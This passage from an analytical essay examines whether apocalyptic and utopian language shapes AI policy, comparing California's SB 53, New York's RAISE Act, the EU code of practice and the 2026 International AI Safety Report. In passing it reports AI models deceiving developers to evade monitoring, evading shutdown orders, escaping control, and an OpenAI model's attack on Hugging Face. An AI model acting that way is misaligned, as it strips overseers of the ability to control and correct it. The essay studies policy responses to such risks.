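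Other members of Congress treated the causes separately. *The Frontier Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists the theft of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring as separate kinds of "critical safety incident". Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had drafted the bill by July. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers loss of control, weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, explains that his proposed "kill switch" has triggers officials could check, including ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or an AI that evades orders to shut down. Bernie Sanders was planning a ban on developing superintelligence, the closest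 match to Coxon's post.

The first three of these proposals existed before 8 September, and the warnings gave their sponsors an audience. This fits Price's argument that a blunt alarm can be good enough to get a danger onto the agenda. It also gives reason to doubt that the alarm erased the distinctions, since lawmakers who had already drawn them used the moment to promote them.

Warnings of doom can also come with specific demands. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. "Plausibly" is vague, and the warning gives no date for the risks, but a senator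 could vote for or against each demand.

### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies that it can be both a true warning and an advertisement. He argues that companies hoping to be worth trillions of dollars need to sell something extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the human species. The claim also implies that the machine can handle everyday tasks such as email. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the warnings help the sale whether or not anyone intends them to.

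On Monday 14 September, after the executives had called for a slowdown, AI-related stocks fell around the world. Investors evidently did not treat the whole episode as good news, but they may have been reacting more to the slowdown, which would cut orders for chips and data centres, than to the prospect of extinction. Stocks also move for many reasons on any one day. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so the fall measured the value of their suppliers and rivals. Private investors were apparently still willing to fund OpenAI, which was raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report relayed by Newsquawk. That would count against the view that the warnings did real commercial damage, although it doesn't show that they raised OpenAI's valuation.

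The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence for Serazio's theory. Advertisers do not normally stop making their product, but OpenAI paused training and held back a finished model, which would have been expensive if it had lasted. The delay was short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level with it. A short, well-publicised delay on grounds of danger is compatible with Serazio's theory, as are the endorsements from Musk and Hassabis, which required no sacrifice from them.

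Four people who pay for chatbots filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by co-ordinating the slowdown. Under their theory the companies gain by supplying less, whereas under Serazio's they gain by persuading people to buy more. Both could be true of the same company at different times, but a theory that counts every possible action as self-interest can't be used to predict what a company will do. Anthropic's lobbying over the injunction power is better evidence of self-interest than its warnings are, because in the lobbying it was defending something specific.

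The strongest evidence against the sales theory is how the warnings began. A departing Anthropic employee accused the company of acting irresponsibly, and its head of alignment science then publicly admitted that it had no plan. Former employees of such companies often keep shares, so they may still have a financial interest after leaving the industry, but these statements were a poor way to raise the value of Anthropic's shares. The September warnings are therefore unlikely to have begun as a publicity campaign. Serazio's weaker claim, that they work as publicity regardless of motive, could still be true.

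The weaker claim needs evidence about buyers, and the existing evidence doesn't favour it. In the second German trial by Silva Luna and colleagues, people who were less afraid of AI trusted a chatbot more, which suggests that fear is a poor way to win customers. Investors and corporate buyers may respond differently, but nobody has tested them. Even if doom does sell, the warnings could still be right, just as warnings about heart disease are right even though drug companies profit from them.

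### Distraction, old panics and the bomb

Two days after Amodei's essay, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made a version of the distraction argument that is close to the distortion claim. She described a typical story "thick with theological overtones", in which an approaching threshold will bring either destruction or salvation. She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as executives began to talk about the end of humanity.

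The month's record doesn't support the simplest version of this argument, that alarm about catastrophe crowds out other concerns about AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 child safety bills on 10 September, seven data centre bills on 21 September and 13 more AI bills on 30 September, including one that forbids employers to leave firing decisions to AI alone. He also vetoed several bills that unions supported. The legislature had done most of this work before Coxon posted anything, so the signings show that the panic did not derail existing plans, but they are little evidence of its effect on new ones. The signatories of the 16 September letter included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which are better known for their concerns about current products. They also asked the Senate to attend to chatbots' effects on children. The two kinds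 of concern seem able to coexist, as Hoes and Gilardi found among the public.

The details of the Senate draft give stronger grounds for Lennard's worry. If Congress stops states from enforcing their own laws on AI risks, a bill written in response to fears of extinction could weaken laws against ordinary harm. How much depends on which risks the bill covers, and the letter's signatories thought the danger serious enough that they made addressing it one of their main demands. The trade-off would be in the statute itself, whether or not voters can worry about both kinds of harm at once.

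Another complaint is that these warnings repeat earlier ones. Serazio opens with a description of a rogue model, alarmed researchers and a call for a moratorium, then reveals that he is talking about March 2023. No catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show that the signatories of that month's open letter were wrong, because they were warning about more powerful systems to come. A repeated alarm deserves less trust if nothing has changed since the last one, but between 2023 and 2026 AI agents had started getting into other people's computers.

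Critics also attack the forecasting record of the people giving the warnings. Asking for a record is fair, but a forecast like Hubinger's is almost impossible to score. Ten years of survival would barely count against it, because a chance of about 10% already makes survival the more likely outcome. Shorter-term forecasts are more useful for judging people, but those that give a year for the arrival of superintelligence have tended to be too vague to be proved wrong. People worried about loss of control had also predicted for years that capable agents would find ways around the restrictions on them, and that prediction held up well in 2026.

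A New York Times editorial likened AI to nuclear weapons. Mudd replied, drawing on Anders, that people can picture a nuclear war but not a loss of control. The hacked websites made a loss of control slightly easier to picture, but a break-in is very different from extinction. The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes September's political response look stronger than it was. Kennedy's test ban bound governments, whereas the accord of 29 September binds companies by their own consent, and the public has to rely on auditors to know whether they comply.

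### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction sentence, published a statement calling Anthropic, where the September warnings had started, "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). The charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, which is roughly what Coxon had written in September. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

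The timing matters to the argument that such warnings help sell AI. Anthropic had filed to go public on 26 October, so critics were using its warnings against it as it prepared to sell shares. The warnings may have made the company seem more powerful, but they also gave its opponents an easily understood charge, that it was building a technology it said could cause extinction.

The signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of predictions that AI will wipe us out. The statement is narrower than the 2023 sentence because it names a company and something the company did, and readers can check whether Anthropic dropped the commitment. But like the 2023 sentence, it unites people who disagree by leaving out what should happen next.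 A safety researcher may have signed because Anthropic is building superintelligence too fast, and an accelerationist because the company frightens the public while asking for regulation. The researcher would want a law that stops the race, which the accelerationist would oppose.

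## How laws and official reports describe AI catastrophe

The Senate talks of September 2026 stalled before anyone published a bill, but California, New York and the European Union already have rules on AI catastrophe. The last step of the distortion claim is that apocalyptic and utopian language makes policy worse. If it does so by hiding the five distinctions, those distinctions should be missing from these rules.

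### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Soares thought too timid. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must have done at least one of these things:

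- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The first of the three causes is misuse, and the third is loss of control. The second could be either, since a criminal might release an AI agent and leave it unsupervised, or the agent might act on its own. California's legislators put these dangers in separate clauses, although critics fear that lawmakers who hear "AI could end humanity" will treat them as one.

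California's act sets only a minimum severity for catastrophic risks. A cyberattack that injures 51 people and human extinction both qualify, and a company has the same duties for each. The word "catastrophe", which can mean the end of the world in a doom message, can therefore refer in Californian law to something closer to an airliner crash. An analysis for the California Assembly gives the minimum in an earlier draft as more than 100 deaths.

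The act describes likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "material". "Foreseeable" means roughly that a sensible person could anticipate the risk, and "material" means that it isn't trivial. Large developers decide for themselves when a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", so one company might act on a one-in-a-million chance while another waits for one in ten.

A rule that describes risk in words can work if someone else supplies a number. American rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which Federal Aviation Administration guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can calculate this probability because they know how often parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update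 the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the act doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 could have helped produce the missing data. It requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but according to a later analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to cases that cause actual harm. Loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. An escape that causes no major damage, like the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Near misses are some of the best evidence of how likely a disaster is, which is why airlines report them.

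The act also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This covers overstating the risk as well as understating it. A company would seem to be breaking the law if it knowingly exaggerated the danger of its product to impress investors, as in the simplest version of the theory that doom sells AI.

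New York's legislators first passed a stricter bill. Their June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or heavy financial damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the changes in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

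The changes replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. They also removed the ban on deployment, New York's strongest remedy, but kept the distinction between causes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's definition almost word for word, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

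The two acts differ more in their opening findings. California's legislators say that AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, while New York's mention "catastrophic risks" without naming any. New York's definition is no vaguer than California's, however, which suggests that vague language does not spread easily into law.

The publicity for the RAISE Act was much closer in tone to the public debate. A press release on the New York State Senate website describes AI as "evolving faster than any technology in human history", promises life-changing medicines, and warns that "in the wrong hands" AI poses catastrophic risks. Another, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, offers protection from "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction". The act's equivalent of "automated crime" is unsupervised AI conduct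 that would be criminal if a human did it. The act also covers models that evade control, whereas "in the wrong hands" describes only misuse.

### Brussels asks for the odds

The EU's AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so European companies have to consider the two separately. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for the makers of the most advanced models to comply with the act's rules on "systemic risk".

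Companies that sign the code must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, and consider examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The same process therefore covers both immediate and extreme harms, at least in principle.

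For each risk, a company defines tiers, usually by what a model can do, and estimates when it will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The code also lists features that help companies identify systemic risks. One is that the damage would take extraordinary effort to repair or would be "permanently irreversible".

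A company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and restrict, withhold or even recall the model. It then repeats the assessment until every risk is acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Because the rule applies to development as well as release, it covers the danger Coxon described, which the reported Senate draft would not have covered.

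The code has a place for all five distinctions, but the companies have to fill them in. An estimate can be a percentage multiplied by a sum in euros, a single word such as "moderate", or the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Budescu's experiments suggest that a regulator who reads "unlikely" may imagine quite different odds from the company that wrote it. Companies also decide how much risk is acceptable, although they normally have to have independent evaluators test the model.

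The EU's AI Office may not be well placed to challenge their forecasts. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting complained that nobody at the office had the job of monitoring frontier AI development. They wanted a unit to do this because the staff were always busy with urgent deadlines.

### A scientific report without recommendations

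Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to it. It reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so its writers didn't need a legal threshold. They describe eight risks in three categories:

- malicious use, which covers criminal content such as scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
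- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks, which cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 and the EU code use "systemic risk" differently. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report uses the term for broad harm to society from widespread use of AI. The code treats an engineered plague as a systemic risk, while the report classes it as malicious use. A minister reading both could be confused, even though Bengio helped lead both projects and both documents are careful and avoid prophecy.

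He also signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, so a person can evidently sign a vague public warning and still distinguish misuse from loss of control when writing for governments. However, the distortion claim is about legislators, and few of them know the subject as well as he does.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. The report is meant to help institutions act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk. To make the range of outcomes clearer, the 2026 edition includes scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting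 tournament on existential risks.

The 2026 edition also narrows its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The distraction hypothesis predicts this kind of change. But the team says it narrowed the scope because others, including a scientific panel at the United Nations, are looking at the broader concerns. The new edition also still covers fraud, deepfakes and job losses.

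### What each text leaves out

| Text | How likely, as against how bad | Cause | When | Reversible? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Minimum harm only; **no probability** beyond "foreseeable and material" | Three kinds of model conduct | Left out | Left out | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Left out | Left out | Same, with 72 hours to report |
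| EU code of practice | Companies must estimate both; **no probability in the code** | Four named risks, others to look for | Companies forecast when they will reach a higher tier | One feature to consider | Assess, add safeguards, withhold or recall |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Discusses both; **no agreed probability of catastrophe** | Eight risks in three categories | Scenarios to 2030 | Discussed for loss of control | None recommended |

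Overall, the official texts explain causes much better than the manifestos do, and the laws and the code are specific about action. Their main omission is probability, as it was in the public warnings and promises. California's laws are written in a very different style from Andreessen's, which is further evidence that eschatological style is not the main reason the odds are missing. The climate panel's method would at least let officials record how little they know.

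The American acts also leave out dates and reversibility. Dates matter less, because a company has to publish its plan whether superintelligence is two years away or 20. But the acts treat a billion dollars of property damage, which can be repaired, the same as a model that has copied itself beyond anyone's reach and may be impossible to recover.

### A golden age, and a line in the sand

Some official texts use end-times language, or something close to it. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which promises that winning the AI race will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Its introduction compares AI to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at the same time. The plan describes a threshold, a race with one winner, and a transformed world afterwards.

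The plan then lists more than 90 federal actions. Most would speed up AI through faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology and fewer regulations. It also tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, which could pressure states that regulate heavily.

Other parts of the plan address dangers that feature in doom messages. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, a control on laboratory supplies suited to preventing misuse. The government would test advanced models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons development. The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes research on interpretability and control.

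The utopian promise evidently didn't stop the planners from being specific, but it did affect what they compared. They don't estimate how likely the golden age is or when it would arrive, and they don't weigh its benefits against the risk of moving too fast. A reader who doubts the promise can't tell how many of the measures would still be worthwhile.

Vice President JD Vance had set the tone in Paris in February 2025, at the AI summit that followed those at Bletchley Park and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He compared the change he expected from AI to the invention of the steam engine. He was most specific about what he opposed, including the cost of complying with European rules on privacy and online content. His main promise was the action plan, which President Trump had already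 ordered in January, so the speech mostly announced a policy already under way.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's speech of 30 November 2026 is the nearest official British equivalent to a doom message. According to the Prime Minister's Office in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", he warned that a tipping point may be near, after which AI would improve itself without human direction. He described a threshold with little time left, but he also named a cause, AI self-improvement, as Coxon did.

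Burnham's measures are real but soft. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. Agreeing principles in 2027 is a slow response if the tipping point is as near as he fears.

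None of the three cases fits the idea that grand language leaves officials with nothing specific to do. The American planners had plenty of specific things to do, and Burnham had institutions in mind, if not laws. It would still be unfair to conclude from these cases that promises lead to policy while warnings lead only to committees, because an action plan is supposed to list actions and a speech isn't, and Burnham spoke too recently for anyone to know what will follow.

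### How researchers read official documents

Paolo Bory and colleagues distinguish between "strong" and "weak" narratives about AI. Strong narratives present AI as humanlike or superintelligent, as a danger to our existence, or as a force that will transform everything and needs urgent attention. Weak narratives describe a specific use in a specific place, such as a translation program or a chatbot. "Weak" doesn't mean unimportant. Bory and colleagues see "a remarkable ambivalence" between the two in policy documents (quoted in Tucker, *WHO and artificial intelligence*, 2025).

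Tucker used the distinction to classify every reference to AI in all eight reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) published between 2021 and 2024 from its foresight exercises. In these exercises, experts discuss which technologies may matter in future. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, to explain why the exercise was urgent. The main text dealt with specific uses of AI in health care and with problems such as poor data, bias and unequal access.

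This pattern resembles New York's, where a general warning comes before a precise definition. It also suggests that strong language in official documents serves to get people to read on. However, Tucker's method makes the result somewhat more likely, because a reference counts as weak if it describes a specific application in context, and a health agency asking experts about specific technologies will produce many of those. The WHO also has reasons to prefer manageable uses of AI, since, as Tucker argues, the exercises support its authority and existing policies, and a defence ministry without those reasons might write differently.

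Documents that lead to different policies can also use almost identical strong language. In "Talking AI into Being" (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and called on the nation to lead. But they described very different futures, in line with each country's politics and economy. Such language therefore does not determine a country's programme.

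A House of Lords committee came closest to making the distortion claim. In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the British government had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety focused on the highest stakes. The committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract ministers from AI's opportunities or from its more limited, immediate risks.

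The committee's report gives odds and dates, which is unusual for an official text. The peers thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of 80–90%. On that scale, the report implies a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade, comparable to the figure of more than 10% that Hubinger gave in September 2026. The peers presumably meant a much smaller chance, but read literally, one of the calmest official assessments of extinction is close to one of the most alarming private ones.

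### Translation or selection

The laws are more precise than the debate. Drafters may translate loose language into exact terms, in which case the language does little harm. Or the loose language may have its effect earlier, by determining which dangers get a law at all.

There is good evidence that lawmakers translate warnings about AI into more precise terms. Drafters in three jurisdictions distinguished misuse from loss of control in years when famous warnings often didn't specify what would cause a catastrophe. Drafters also have a practical reason to be precise, because companies can challenge a vague rule in court. The weakness of this explanation is that lawmakers can translate a warning precisely and still get it wrong. They may have done so in the Senate talks, where a warning about self-improving AI apparently became a bill about weapons.

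The evidence for selection is mostly about timing. The British government announced the Bletchley Park summit, which led to the international report, on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction sentence appeared. But governments don't usually plan a summit in eight days, so the sentence may have helped officials pursue an idea they already had.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risk, in February 2024, four months before current and former OpenAI employees published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly opens with that letter. The analyst presents the bill as a way to strengthen the obligations that the letter called weak, and to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models more advanced than any yet known. The letter helped to justify a bill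 that already existed, much as Coxon's post later helped the senators' bill.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the best-known warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The proposal concentrated on everyday uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Negotiators added the rules on systemic risk in 2023. The warnings may have influenced that addition, but the act kept its rules on harm from everyday uses.

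The choice of which dangers to cover may matter most for those that develop slowly. Laws in California and New York count only harm from a single incident, so Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, built from many small disruptions, could happen without any one of them meeting the definition. Similarly, people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state without any single incident meeting it. An apocalypse is also sudden, and lawmakers who have heard mostly about sudden disasters might write laws about those.

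Lawyers also have an ordinary reason to focus on single events, because it is far easier to show that a company's model contributed to one event than to a trend. The EU drafters did include cascading risks and concentration of power, which suggests that a legislature can cover slow harms if it wants to. They required an assessment of these risks instead of defining an incident, and legislators in New York and California could add such a requirement without agreeing on how likely a slow catastrophe is.
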